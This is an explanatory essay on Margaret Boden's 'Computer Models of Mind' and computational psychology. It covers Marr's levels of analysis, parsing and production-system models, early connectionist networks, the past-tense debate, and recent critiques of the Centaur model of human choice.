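# Margaret Boden's "Computer Models of Mind" (1988) and the case for computational psychology

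## The book and what it means by computational psychology

Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Mind* (1988) surveys attempts to explain the mind by treating mental processes as computations. Boden (1936–2025) was a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. Cambridge University Press published the 289-page book, subtitled *Computational Approaches in Theoretical Psychology*, in the series Problems in the Behavioural Sciences. Boden is interested in programs as theories of how people and animals see, talk, reason and learn, and she calls the field that builds such theories "computational psychology". She claims that if a science of psychology is possible at all, it "must be capable of being expressed in computational terms" (quoted by the Bergen philosopher Tore Nordenstam in *Book Reviews*, 1989).

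The bookseller Powell's lists nine chapters. After the introduction, two chapters cover vision, the second of them focusing on connectionist models, which are networks of simple units working in parallel. The next two cover language, one on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and one on meaning. Chapter 6 covers reasoning and rationality, and chapter 7 covers learning and development. In chapter 8, Boden asks "Is computational psychology possible?" and answers yes. Chapter 9 is the conclusion. Most chapters open with questions, according to Nordenstam. Boden starts the one on parsing with the remark "Just off to buy Ruskin's birthday card" and asks whether a hearer works out the grammar before interpreting the words or does both at once.

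### The book's place in Boden's work

Boden came to computational psychology through *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* by Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960). She told Aisling Irwin (1995), for *Creative computing*, that she read it standing in a bookshop in the early 1960s, when she had just arrived at Harvard for a doctorate. Miller, Galanter and Pribram wanted to describe "how actions are controlled by an organism's internal representation of its universe" (quoted by Lois Bloom). They proposed a basic unit of behaviour with four stages: test, operate, test, exit. Boden used eating as an example when Alan Macfarlane interviewed her for *Maggie Boden* (2015). You test whether the thing in your mouth is sweet or sour, operate by swallowing it or spitting it out, test again, and eventually exit.

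She thought it "hugely simplistic" to extend this to the whole of psychology, but said that the book changed her life. She took from it a kind of question. Boden remembered her philosophy teacher at Cambridge, Margaret Masterman, an early researcher in machine translation, asking what is in the mind. Anyone who writes a program, however, has to say how the mind works: which processes run, and in what order. Boden added that one can ask such questions without writing programs, and she approached the mind that way from then on.

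*Computer Models of Mind* was Boden's fifth book, going by the publication list on Academia Europaea's page *Margaret Boden*. Irwin described *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) as a guide to AI for perplexed non-computer scientists. *Minds and Mechanisms* (1981) was more philosophical. According to the magazine Creative Computing (1983), its four questions were about the nature of the mind, the concepts that an adequate theoretical psychology needs, how a mind can be embodied, and how psychology relates to physiology and biology. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Machines with a Point of View*, found the book somewhat breathless and said it combined strong claims with judicious disclaimers. One of those claims was that we now have "machines with a point of view of their own".

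The 1988 book has a narrower aim. Boden works through the question about theoretical psychology topic by topic, asking what existing models have explained about seeing or understanding a sentence. The tone seems to have changed too. Nordenstam, who was not enthusiastic about the field, called the chapters clear and their assessments sensible and critical.

### Three shared assumptions

Computational psychologists disagree about many things, but according to Nordenstam, Boden says on pages 5 and 6 that they share at least three assumptions.

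One is that some effective procedure generates every psychological phenomenon. An effective procedure is a precisely specified set of instructions that anyone, or any machine, can follow step by step without judgement. Most people learn one at school for adding two whole numbers, written one above the other:

1. Start at the right-hand column, with a carry of 0.
2. Add the digits in that column and the carry.
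3. Write the last digit of the result under the column. If the result is 10 or more, set the carry to 1; otherwise set it to 0.
4. If there is another column to the left, move to it and go back to step 2. If there is none, write down the carry if it is 1, and stop.

For 47 + 38, the right-hand column gives 7 + 8 + 0 = 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. The next column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. You write 8, and since no columns remain, the answer is 85. You can follow these steps without a knack for numbers, or even an idea of what numbers are.

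Boden's wording requires the instructions to define "the succession of mental states within the mind", not just to produce the right answers. Someone else may add 40 and 30, then 7 and 8, then 70 and 15. That person also gets 85, but through different intermediate states, so explaining how they did it requires a different psychological theory.

Computational psychologists, as Boden describes them, assume that the mind follows a procedure even when nobody can state the steps, as in recognising a friend across the street or getting a joke. The assumption is much bolder in these cases than in arithmetic, where teachers explain the procedure. No single failure can refute it, since a program that is bad at understanding jokes discredits only the procedure in that program. The assumption is therefore more like a research policy than a finding, and the case for it has to come from successful theories.

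Boden next assumes that the mind is a representational system. A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something, such as an object, a sentence or a goal. Psychology is then the study of the computational processes by which mental representations "are constructed, organized, interpreted, and transformed", which is what she means by computational psychology.

Boden and Mellor (1984) had already debated how far the definition reaches in *What Is Computational Psychology?* Boden called computation, in the broadest sense, "the drawing of inferences from representations". The philosopher D. H. Mellor accepted that definition and gave the everyday example of seeing a rainbow and inferring that it is raining. One inner state represents the rainbow, and from it you produce another that represents the rain. Such states need not be conscious. You open a tap because you believe that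 water flows only through open taps, but you hardly ever think about that belief.

A representation can also shape behaviour when it is wrong. Boden gave Macfarlane the example of hysterical paralysis, which had interested her since before university. A patient cannot move an arm except under hypnosis, so nerve damage is not the cause. The paralysis follows the layman's idea of an arm as a separate thing that stops at the shoulder. A psychologist who left out the patient's idea of the arm would have trouble explaining why the paralysis stops where it does.

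Mellor's difficulty was with vision. Boden's model of good computational psychology was David Marr's theory, in which seeing begins with an array of light intensities on the retina and passes through a series of representations. But people who see a rainbow have no beliefs about light intensities on their retinas. Nor do retinas have beliefs, because beliefs cause action by combining with desires, and a retina has no desires. So if the states of a retina represent anything, they must do so in some other way than beliefs do. Merely changing in step with the light isn't enough, since most things expand when heated, yet their volumes do not represent their temperatures.

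A defender might answer that the retinal states count as representations because the brain then computes with them. Mellor asked why anyone should call those later stages computation. This is a fair question, because Boden had defined computation in terms of representations. Her assumption is easy to accept for inferences from one belief to another but disputable for the early stages of seeing, which is a problem because the theory of those stages was her best example.

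The remaining assumption is that neuroscience can be computational too, if it studies which "logical operations or functional relations" networks of nerve cells embody. For example, a very simplified nerve cell might have two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either active (1) or silent (0), and fire when *x* + *y* ≥ 2. It fires only if both inputs are active, so it embodies the logical operation "and". With a threshold of 1 instead of 2, the same cell embodies "or". The encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Science* traces this way of thinking to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who proved in 1943 that every statement in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", corresponds to some network of idealised nerve cells.

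The entry also gives examples closer to biology. Some cells in the retina or visual cortex compute light gradients, and cells in a female cricket's brain let it pick out the song of males of its own species. In both cases, a researcher can ask what the cells compute as well as what they are made of. Both questions fit the scheme Boden took from Marr, which separates the task, the steps that accomplish it and the hardware that carries them out.

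### What computational psychology is not

When Miller and colleagues wrote their book, behaviourism dominated psychology. Behaviourists studied observable stimuli and responses and took little interest in the "black box" between them. Computational psychologists also use behaviour as evidence, but they use it to work out what happens between stimulus and response. If a child answers 75 to 47 + 38, a behaviourist could record a wrong response. A computational psychologist could also take it as evidence that the child forgot to carry, since the column procedure without the carry gives exactly 75.

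Computational psychology also differs from AI as a whole. *Cognitive Science* distinguishes technological AI, which aims to get a task done, from psychological AI, which aims to understand minds. A chess program that examines every legal possibility for several moves ahead can succeed as engineering even though people don't play that way. Similarly, a pocket calculator and a child can both get 85 for 47 + 38, but the calculator's circuits don't explain how the child adds. Boden thought the two aims had diverged over the years. In Macfarlane's interview, she gave the example of the translation software of the time, which matched texts statistically without parsing them.

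Using a computer does not make someone a computational psychologist. Many psychologists use one to analyse their data but have no computational ideas in their theories, and some computational theories are still too sketchy to program.

Boden uses "computational" broadly enough to include connectionism. In 1984 she described people as connectionist systems, "made up of locally communicating units functioning in parallel" (quoted by Mellor). She did not think the brain resembles a desktop computer, with one processor working through a stored list of instructions. The idea that computational psychologists believe this is probably the most harmful confusion about their work. Her usage is common, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* also counts connectionism among the computational accounts of the mind. Some philosophers, however, keep the word for programs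 that apply rules to symbols, and the choice affects how much Boden is claiming. Her statement that any scientific psychology must be computational would be very risky on this narrow usage, since a successful network model would refute it. The wide usage makes her statement much safer but less informative about what the mind is like.

### Two disputes within the field

According to the publisher's description, reprinted by Powell's, one of two basic questions on which computational psychologists disagree is whether to model the mind with digital computers or with parallel systems that are more like brains. The column procedure for addition is a small symbolic model that applies explicit rules to symbols. A connectionist network has no such list of rules, and its behavior depends on the strengths of the links between its units.

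This makes the assumption about effective procedures somewhat harder to apply. The network still follows a procedure, because each unit has an exact rule for when to switch on. But the states of single units may not be the "mental states" whose succession the procedure is supposed to define. Boden wanted to keep both kinds of model. In a passage that Irwin quotes, she later called it a mistake to think that "sequential computer programs cannot possibly teach us anything about ...". Her reason was that a program running one step at a time may still identify the processes that people run in parallel.

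The other dispute is about whether programs consist of meaningless patterns or embody genuine meaning and help to explain it. You could carry out the column procedure perfectly while taking the digits for mere shapes. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that computational theories cannot help us understand the mind because they are purely formal. In *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988), Boden replied that he was mistaken. But a few years earlier, according to Putnam, she had denied in *Minds and Mechanisms* that computers could, even in principle, have states that are about anything, except in a metaphorical sense.

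## How a program can be a theory of vision, language, reasoning or learning

Most of *Computer Models of Mind* is about whether particular programs explain anything about how people see, talk, reason or learn. A program can work without explaining any of this, so Boden needed a standard for judging theories. She took it from David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

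### Marr's three levels

Marr thought that theorists of vision had skipped the most basic question. According to *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, he found neuroscientists too focused on circuits and AI researchers too focused on data structures and algorithms. Neither group had explained what problem vision solves for the organism. He wanted an account at three levels:

1. The task analysis states what a mental ability has to achieve and under what constraints. Marr called this the "computational" level, which is confusing, since most people take computation to mean the steps.
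2. The algorithmic level gives the steps by which a person or animal carries out the task, and the representations that those steps work on.
3. The hardware level describes the neural or electronic parts that carry out the steps.

A task analysis also has to explain why the goal is appropriate and, in Marr's words, "the logic of the strategy by which it can be carried out" (quoted in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited*).

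Finding an edge in an image is a simple example. Suppose a camera records the brightness of six neighbouring points as 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. Subtracting each number from the next gives 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. Doing the same with these differences gives 0, 40, −40, 0. The change of sign, from 40 to −40, marks the edge between the third point and the fourth.

The task is to find where brightness changes sharply, because objects often begin or end there. Subtracting twice and looking for a change of sign belongs to the algorithmic level. Subtracting once and looking for the largest difference, 40, is a different algorithm that finds the same edge. The hardware might be a chip or a layer of nerve cells.

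In *Vision*, Marr (1982) accepted a smoothed version of this double subtraction as an adequate description of what the retina does. He added that a physiologist would still want to know how the retina computes it, and that a receptor chemist would hardly accept that the description had anything to do with the retina. The two specialists are asking about different levels, and Marr thought a full explanation must eventually satisfy everyone.

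The scheme also helps with the dispute over digital computers and parallel systems. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves. A computer can calculate the transform one step at a time and an optical device can do it in parallel, but the mathematics is the same. Marr therefore placed the difference between serial and parallel processing at the algorithmic level. If he was right, a serial program can have the correct task analysis even when the brain works in parallel, which supports Boden's defence of such programs.

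### Mathematics first, evidence second

On page 60, Boden sums up Marr's strategy as deriving psychological hypotheses from abstract mathematical criteria for doing the task as well as possible, then modifying them in light of what physiologists and psychologists know.

Edge detection shows why the mathematics is useful. Real images are noisy. If the second point in the row has a brightness of 12 instead of 10, the second differences become −4, 42, −40, 0, which change sign twice although there is only one real edge. Blurring the image first weakens such noise, but too much blurring makes the edge hard to locate. In *Theory of edge detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) wanted a filter that would pick out changes at one scale without losing their position. These aims conflict, and the bell-shaped Gaussian curve gives the best compromise. Marr and Hildreth proposed blurring the image with this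 curve, taking the second derivative (the continuous version of second differences) and finding where the result crosses zero. They would do this at several scales, since an image contains both fine and coarse changes.

Evidence can overturn an elegant hypothesis, as an example from Marr's 1977 article shows. Bela Julesz proposed that people can tell two visual textures apart only if the textures differ in their first-order statistics (how common each brightness is) or second-order statistics (how often pairs of brightnesses occur a given distance apart). But Julesz also found textures with different second-order statistics that people could not tell apart. Marr preferred a messier theory in which texture vision depends on how the visual system groups local features.

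Marr's method seems to appeal to Boden because it meets two requirements she sets for a theory. It gives the theorist a reason to propose one procedure rather than another, and it leaves that procedure open to experimental test.

### What is seeing for?

Boden accepted Marr's strategy but not all of his theory of vision. Marr thought that the job of vision is to work out from images "what is present in the world, and where it is" (quoted by Linton, Morgan and colleagues, 2023, in *New Approaches to 3D Vision*). In his view, the basic task is to get from a flat image to a three-dimensional scene. Boden replied that this is not obviously "the basic purpose for which the visual system has evolved" (p. 53).

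Simple animals lend her objection some support. Marr himself praised Tomaso Poggio and Werner Reichardt's analysis of how houseflies orient themselves by sight. A fly can keep a target in front of it without a model of the room, by turning whenever the target drifts to one side.

Engineers have faced the same question. Linton and colleagues describe how Rodney Brooks built autonomous robots in the mid-1980s without a complete internal model of the world, which he thought was impossible to obtain and unnecessary. They also report Sergey Levine and Dhruv Shah's more recent argument that a robot finding its way outdoors needs to know which ground it can cross, and that shape is a poor guide. A robot can drive through tall grass that looks like a barrier, but may get stuck in mud that looks flat. Later neural networks learned to recognise objects without first computing their three-dimensional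 surfaces.

Some evidence also supports Marr. Linton and colleagues cite experiments in which an explicit depth map improved an artificial agent's performance on some tasks and helped it cope with unfamiliar surroundings. *A computational and evolutionary perspective on the role of representation* (1994) defends reconstructing the scene as a promising framework for general-purpose vision in people and machines. Boden's doubt seems right about vision as a whole, but human vision may well provide a model of the scene, among other things.

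A mistake in the task analysis affects everything built on it because, as *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* emphasises, the task analysis determines which phenomenon the theorist is trying to explain. For example, a shopper with £100 who wants two things that cost £47 and £38 might round the prices up to £50 and £40, get £90, and know that she can afford both. A psychologist who thinks her task is exact addition will treat 90 as an error, since the right answer is 85, and will look for a fault in how she carries digits. The psychologist's program might be rigorous and even reproduce the "error", but it would explain something she was not doing. Similarly, distorted depth perception is a failure if vision is for building an accurate model, but may be harmless if vision is for guiding action.

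### Interpreting drawings of solid objects

Boden's second chapter covers polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and wedges. David Waltz's program for interpreting line drawings is a standard example of work in this field, though not necessarily one Boden uses. A line in such a drawing can stand for a convex edge, like the edge of a table, a concave edge, like the one where a wall meets the floor, or an occluding edge, where a surface ends and hides whatever is behind it.

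The program starts with a list of the combinations that are physically possible wherever lines meet. It then crosses off combinations that don't fit with those at neighbouring junctions. A simplified version of the method works like this for a cube with three visible faces:

1. Three lines meet in a Y in the middle of the drawing. Five combinations are possible there. All three lines may be convex, all three may be concave, or one may be concave and the other two occluding, which can happen in three ways.
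2. Each of these lines runs to a junction shaped like an arrow and forms the arrow's shaft. The shaft of an arrow can be convex or concave but never occluding, so the program crosses off three of the five combinations.
3. If the cube floats in front of a background, the lines of its outline are occluding. An arrow with two occluding barbs must have a convex shaft. That eliminates the all-concave combination, and the Y has to be a solid corner pointing towards the viewer.

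Waltz's own program also dealt with shadows. Marr thought it was perhaps the only really successful early AI program that was a set of interacting processes without a clean theory behind it.

The program is less convincing as psychology. Even if it interprets drawings correctly, the drawings that are hard for it may not be the ones that are hard for people, and it may not go through the possibilities in the same order. It also starts from a tidy line drawing, so it doesn't explain how we get from light on the retina to lines. Boden's standard requires experiments on such points, even if the program labels cubes successfully.

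### The Ruskin sentence

In her chapter on parsing, Boden gives the example "Just off to buy Ruskin's birthday card", which has no subject or main verb but which people understand easily. She asks whether understanding it must involve syntactic transformations, which are rules that turn one grammatical structure into another. A hearer might restore the missing words to get "I am just off to buy Ruskin's birthday card", and then analyse that sentence. Or perhaps the hearer never works out a full structure, because "off", "buy" and "card" already convey most of the message.

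Programs can help to make such questions testable. Consider a simple parser that reads one word at a time and pursues one analysis at a time. It would handle "The horse raced past the barn fell" as follows:

1. It takes "the horse" as the subject.
2. "Raced" could be the main verb, or it could begin a description of the horse, as in "the horse that someone raced". The parser chooses the main verb.
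3. It attaches "past the barn" and has a complete sentence.
4. "Fell" fits nowhere. The parser has to go back to "raced" and try the other option.

People also get stuck at "fell" in "The horse raced past the barn fell." The sentence is grammatical, and *A Computational Model of Syntactic Processing* makes this obvious by supplying a context in which someone raced one horse past a meadow and another past a barn. A parser that kept every analysis open would have no trouble with the sentence, which would make it a worse theory of how people parse, even though it would be a better program.

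Similar sentences bear on Boden's question about whether grammar comes before meaning. Readers tend to stumble over "The doctor sent for the patient died" but not over "The flowers sent for the patient died". The two sentences have the same grammar, but flowers can't send for anyone, so readers seem to use meaning early enough to avoid the wrong analysis. This counts against the idea that people finish analysing the grammar before they use meaning, though it is compatible with a parser that proposes analyses and uses meaning to choose between them.

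Pereplyotchik (2011), in *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, presents behavioural and neurophysiological evidence that hearers build mental representations of syntax. Later programs had to match much more human evidence. Lewis, in *An Architecturally-based Theory of Human Sentence Comprehension*, designed NL-Soar to account for misleading sentences, harmless ambiguities, clauses nested too deeply to follow and the time course of comprehension.

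Boden also asks what we understand about the speaker. We gather that the speaker is leaving now, has not bought the card yet, and probably knows Ruskin. A parser provides none of these inferences, even if its grammatical analysis is perfect. Some of them depend on knowing what people do on birthdays.

Marr himself noticed that language also raises a problem for his standard. He wrote in 1977 that Noam Chomsky's idea of a theory of English syntax was exactly what he meant by a task analysis, but later in the same article he doubted that any such theory existed. He thought some problems have no simpler description than the processes that solve them. His example was protein folding, where so many forces matter at one moment or another that any simplified theory leaves out something crucial. Grammar might similarly be a collection of useful conventions for turning a thought into a string of words.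 If so, researchers cannot always start with the clean task analysis that Boden often recommends.

### Solving puzzles and arranging blocks

The classic symbolic models of reasoning are the production systems of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. A production system is a set of if-then rules that act on a short-term memory. The program looks for a rule whose "if" part matches the contents of memory, carries out the "then" part, and repeats.

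One of the puzzles Newell and Simon studied was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A simplified production system could begin like this:

1. If you know both digits in a column, add them. The right-hand column is D + D, so 5 + 5 = 10. T is 0, and there is a carry of 1.
2. If a column adds a letter to itself with a carry of 1, the result is odd. The next column is L + L, so R is odd.
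3. If you know one digit in a column, work out the smallest possible result. The left-hand column is D + G, and G is at least 1, so R is more than 5. R must therefore be 7 or 9.

Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving such puzzles and compared the transcripts with the steps of their programs. This is a much stronger test than checking only the answer, because the order of the intermediate states must match too, as Boden's definition of psychological procedures requires.

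Marr still disliked production systems. He thought psychologists should begin with things people do fluently, such as seeing, rather than things they do badly, such as letter puzzles and mental arithmetic, because reliable performance suggests a sound underlying method. He also accused Newell and Simon of studying a mechanism instead of a problem, and complained that the only thing in the mechanism's favor was that production systems "cannot do something we cannot do". He compared them to Fourier analysis in vision, which reproduces some visual illusions but explains little about how we get from an image to a description of the scene.

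Marr's criticism is too harsh in one respect, because a think-aloud transcript is evidence about the steps a person takes, even without a general theory of what problem-solving is for. But he was right that a program's match with the transcript doesn't show why those steps are good ones or whether people would use them outside the puzzle. A model can therefore do well on one of Boden's demands, accounting for the succession of mental states, and badly on another, task analysis.

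Production systems can also describe development. In the 1970s, the psychologist Richard Young wrote some to model how children arrange blocks by size, a task that Jean Piaget had made famous. Suppose a child wants to line up five blocks, 1 to 5 centimetres tall, from tallest to shortest. A child whose only rule is to add any block to the end of the row will probably make a jumble. A child who also has a rule to put a block back if it is taller than the one before it may start with the 3-centimetre block, build 3, 2, 1, and have two blocks left that won't fit at the end. A child with a further rule, to pick the tallest remaining block each time, gets the row right immediately.

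Young compared his rules with what individual children did. On this approach, a child may improve by gaining one rule at a time, without a sudden change in the whole way of thinking. But listing the child's rules before and after a change does not explain how the child came up with the new rule, which is a serious omission in a theory of learning.

### Does writing a program improve a theory?

The best argument for programming is that it exposes gaps in a theory. Philip Johnson-Laird argues in *The Computer and the Mind* that students of the mind don't always know that they don't know what they are talking about, and that the surest way to find out is to try to write a program. The theory in a working program may be false, "but at least it is coherent".

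The Ruskin sentence shows how this helps. A programmer has to specify which missing words hearers restore, and "I am" is not always right. If someone has just asked where Ann is, the missing words are "she is". The theory therefore has to include an account of how hearers use the conversation, which is easy to overlook when the claim is only that they restore the missing words.

Boden thinks this kind of precision will last. She writes on page 262 that attention to theoretical detail has set "a standard of rigour and clarity", and that psychologists should never again be content with less. But she also insists on task analysis and experimental tests, and a running program guarantees neither. The usual cautionary example is Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program from the 1960s, which could turn a remark about being unhappy into a question about it by rearranging the words. Marr reports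 that Weizenbaum came to regard Eliza as mimicry that taught little about how people converse.

Another difficulty is that every program contains details that have nothing to do with psychology. Marr warned that the key to a problem can disappear under a "mound of small administrative decisions". Even in the edge detector, the programmer must decide how to handle the points at the two ends of the row, which have only one neighbour. If she fills the space beyond the row with zeros, the brightness seems to jump from 0 to 10 at one end and from 50 to 0 at the other, and the program reports two edges that nobody sees. This isn't evidence against the theory, because the zeros were not a claim about vision. But a theorist has to say in advance which parts of the program are claims about the mind. Otherwise she can dismiss any failure as a programming detail and count any success as support for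 the theory.

Mellor raised a more basic objection in his exchange with Boden (Boden and Mellor). We can compute a bubble's surface area from its volume, but the bubble doesn't compute its area. Likewise, he argued, the fact that we can infer each stage of seeing from the one before does not show that the visual system makes those inferences. A successful program can't settle this question, but it can yield predictions about errors, timing and intermediate steps, which give psychologists a reason to prefer one procedure to another.

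Boden did not expect the existing programs to pass all such tests. She writes on page 264 that "current computational approaches will very likely not suffice" and predicts that researchers will develop different types of models.

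## Early neural networks in the book and since

Boden devoted a chapter to connectionist networks, one alternative to symbolic programs. Each link in such a network has a weight, a number that measures its strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the weights model the effects of synapses, where one nerve cell acts on another.

### How a network computes and learns

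A unit has a threshold, like the simplified nerve cell that computes "and", but it adds up the weights of the links from active units. A positive weight pushes it towards switching on and a negative weight holds it back.

Networks learn by changing their weights. Suppose a toy network has to decide whether to add "-ed" to a verb. One input unit is on for every verb and another is on only for "go". The output unit adds "-ed" if its total is at least 1. Both weights start at 0. If the output unit wrongly stays off, the learning rule adds 1 to the weight of every active input. If it wrongly comes on, the rule subtracts 1. Training might go like this:

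1. "Go" gives 0 + 0 = 0, so there is no "-ed". That is correct, and the weights stay as they are.
2. "Walk" activates only the general verb unit and gives 0. That is wrong, so the verb weight rises to 1.
3. "Go" now gives 1 + 0 = 1, and the network produces "goed". Both weights fall by 1, to 0 and −1.
4. "Walk" gives 0 again, so the verb weight goes back up to 1.
5. "Go" gives 1 − 1 = 0 and "walk" gives 1. Both are correct.

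If you now try "jump", which was not in the training data, the total is 1 and the network adds "-ed". It got "go" right, then wrong, then right again, although nobody gave it a rule about past tenses.

A network this simple cannot learn to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is active. Each weight would have to be at least 1 for either input alone to reach the threshold. Both inputs together would then give at least 2, and the unit would switch on when it shouldn't. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). In *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert site, Papert complained that people took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown something much more limited about networks with one layer.

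An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. If it comes on only when both inputs are active, and has a weight of −2 to the output, the total for both inputs is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The middle unit is hard to train because nobody has specified what it should do. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight contributed to it.

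### Matching the two eyes' images

Some networks of the period did not learn. In *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, Marr and Poggio (1976) derived their network's connections from an analysis of the task. Each eye sees a scene from a slightly different place, so an object's position differs between the two images. This difference, called disparity, indicates how far away the object is. To measure it, the visual system must first find which point in one image matches which point in the other. With four identical dots in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, and only four are correct.

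People can match the images from their two eyes without recognising anything in them. Julesz made pairs of pictures that look like random dots, but when you view one with each eye, a shape stands out in depth. Marr and Poggio used two facts about the physical world to explain how this might be possible. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot should have at most one partner. Matter also holds together in objects with mostly smooth surfaces, so neighbouring dots usually have similar disparities.

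Their network has a unit for every possible pair. Units that use the same dot inhibit each other, and neighbouring units with the same disparity excite each other. A simplified version with four evenly spaced dots on a flat surface shows how the network settles. All 16 units start on. Each unit starts with 1 point, gains 1 for every other active unit with the same disparity, loses ½ for every active unit that shares one of its dots, and stays on if it ends with at least 1 point.

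Every unit begins with six rivals, three for each of its dots, which together take 3 points off its score. A correct pair has three others with the same disparity, so it gets 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 and stays on. A false pair has at most two, so it gets no more than 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 and switches off. In the next round the correct units have no active rivals and get 4. Each false unit has two active rivals and no support, so it gets 0. Nothing changes after that. The network has found the right match for the whole picture, although each unit responded only to the units linked to it.

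Marr and Poggio proved that their own version reaches a stable state when given random-dot pictures, and it solved the examples they gave it. They were much more cautious about whether the brain works this way. Their network needs many groups of cells, each tuned to a different disparity. If the brain has only three groups, for objects nearer than the point you are looking at, level with it and beyond it, there are few false matches to remove, and eye movements must play a larger part. They thought only physiology could settle the question.

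This network is typical of the field, but it may not be one of Boden's examples, since neither Nordenstam's review nor the chapter list at Powell's names the networks in her chapter on vision. It suits her standard very well, because Marr and Poggio began with what the task requires and why. Qian and Sejnowski (1989), in *Learning to Solve Random-Dot Stereograms of Dense and Transparent Surfaces*, later trained a network that learned the same two constraints from examples, so a theorist doesn't have to build them in. But without Marr and Poggio's analysis, it would have been harder to say what this network had learned.

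### Were networks a rival to symbolic models?

Boden's computational psychology includes networks, so the open question for her was which kind of model suits which ability. Nordenstam's *Book Reviews* does not report an answer from her. The chapter titles offer a hint, since the only one that mentions connectionism is about vision.

That would fit a common view of the time, that networks were better suited to vision than to language. Vision involves reconciling many uncertain local clues at once, which networks do well. A sentence can contain one clause inside another. A symbolic program handles this easily by applying the same rule again, but it was awkward for the networks of the 1980s. Still, a chapter title is weak evidence of what Boden thought about language.

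Minsky criticized both sides. In *Logical vs. Analogical* he wrote that symbolic systems were too constrained to handle exceptions or use approximate knowledge. Connectionists had tried to build learning systems with as little structure as possible, but even an apparently neutral design contains assumptions about which things are similar. The toy verb network has this problem, since it handles "go" only because someone gave the word its own unit.

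### The past-tense network

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland used a neural network to model how children learn English past tenses, a subject associated with the symbolic approach. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed" for a period, then "went" again. The usual explanation was that they first memorise the word, then discover the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted their network to produce the same pattern without being given a rule.

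Their network had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, with a link from every input to every output. Each unit stood for features of three sounds in a row. The learning rule was of the same general kind as the toy network's. They trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular. Soon after they added the new verbs, the network began to treat irregular verbs as regular, but it then recovered and by the end was nearly perfect on all 420. On 86 verbs that weren't in its training, it got most of the sound features right.

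Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long attack, *On Language and Connectionism*, in 1988. They pointed out that the network could get most of a word's features right and still get the word wrong. It failed on about a third of the unfamiliar regular verbs. For "mail" it produced something like "membled", which is not a mistake children make, though they make many others with verbs.

Pinker and Prince also objected to the training schedule. The share of regular verbs jumped from 20 per cent (2 of 10) to 80 per cent (336 of 420) just before the network's errors began. Children's vocabularies show no such jump when they start saying "goed". This objection seems to deserve the most weight, because the network's main achievement was to reproduce the course of children's learning, and much of the network's course came from the order in which Rumelhart and McClelland presented the verbs.

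Another objection was that the network received only sounds. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung", so no network with this input could get both right. This is a fault in the design, but not obviously in connectionism, since a modeller could add units for meaning. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, treat it as a separate question whether inherent limits of networks cause the model's inadequacies.

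The criticism came out in the same year as *Computer Models of Mind*, probably too late for Boden to discuss it at length. It is unclear from the reviews whether the book covers the network at all. Her history of cognitive science, *Mind as Machine* (2006), has a section on the network in a long chapter on connectionism.

By then she was explicit that the definition of computation had to include networks. According to Müller's *Review of Margaret Boden, 'Mind as Machine'* (2008), she acknowledged that the precise definition, based on Turing machines, does not cover connectionist AI. She thought that keeping to it was "as unreasonable as restricting 'physics' to the mathematics available to Galileo". Müller doubted that any wider definition could hold cognitive science together. One of Boden's suggestions, that computation is whatever methods computer modellers actually use, sounded circular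 to him. And if computation means any processing of information, he argued, then everything is a computer and saying that the mind is one is trivial. This is a good objection to the definition, but it doesn't affect the individual models, since Marr and Poggio's network makes the same predictions whatever we call it.

### Centaur: prediction without explanation?

Neural networks now dominate AI, and some predict human behaviour better than psychologists' own models. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced one called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out every experiment as text. In one, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines, and Centaur predicts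 the next pick from the instructions and the results so far.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Converted to probabilities, the published scores mean that Centaur gave the choice a person actually made a probability of roughly 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the specialised models. It also did well when the experimenters replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, or added a third slot machine.

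Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accept that Centaur predicts behaviour but deny that it is a step towards a theory of cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. They argue that a real theory rules out some results. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become more available as time passes. Centaur could probably learn to predict such data just as well if trained on them. Marr had complained that the only thing in favour of production systems was that they share our limitations, and on Orr and colleagues' account Centaur does not share them.

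Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. They chose the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A model that understood this would have answered J every time and predicted people's choices badly. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It beat them on two even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of past choices. People's choices contain patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and a network can exploit these without representing the task. But Centaur did better with the original text in every case, so it was using some of the context.

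Predicting a participant's next choice is also easier than behaving like a participant. Binz and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back to it in three tasks and got human-like results. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used a similar test, and later researchers cite it as evidence that Centaur's choices depend on one another differently from people's.

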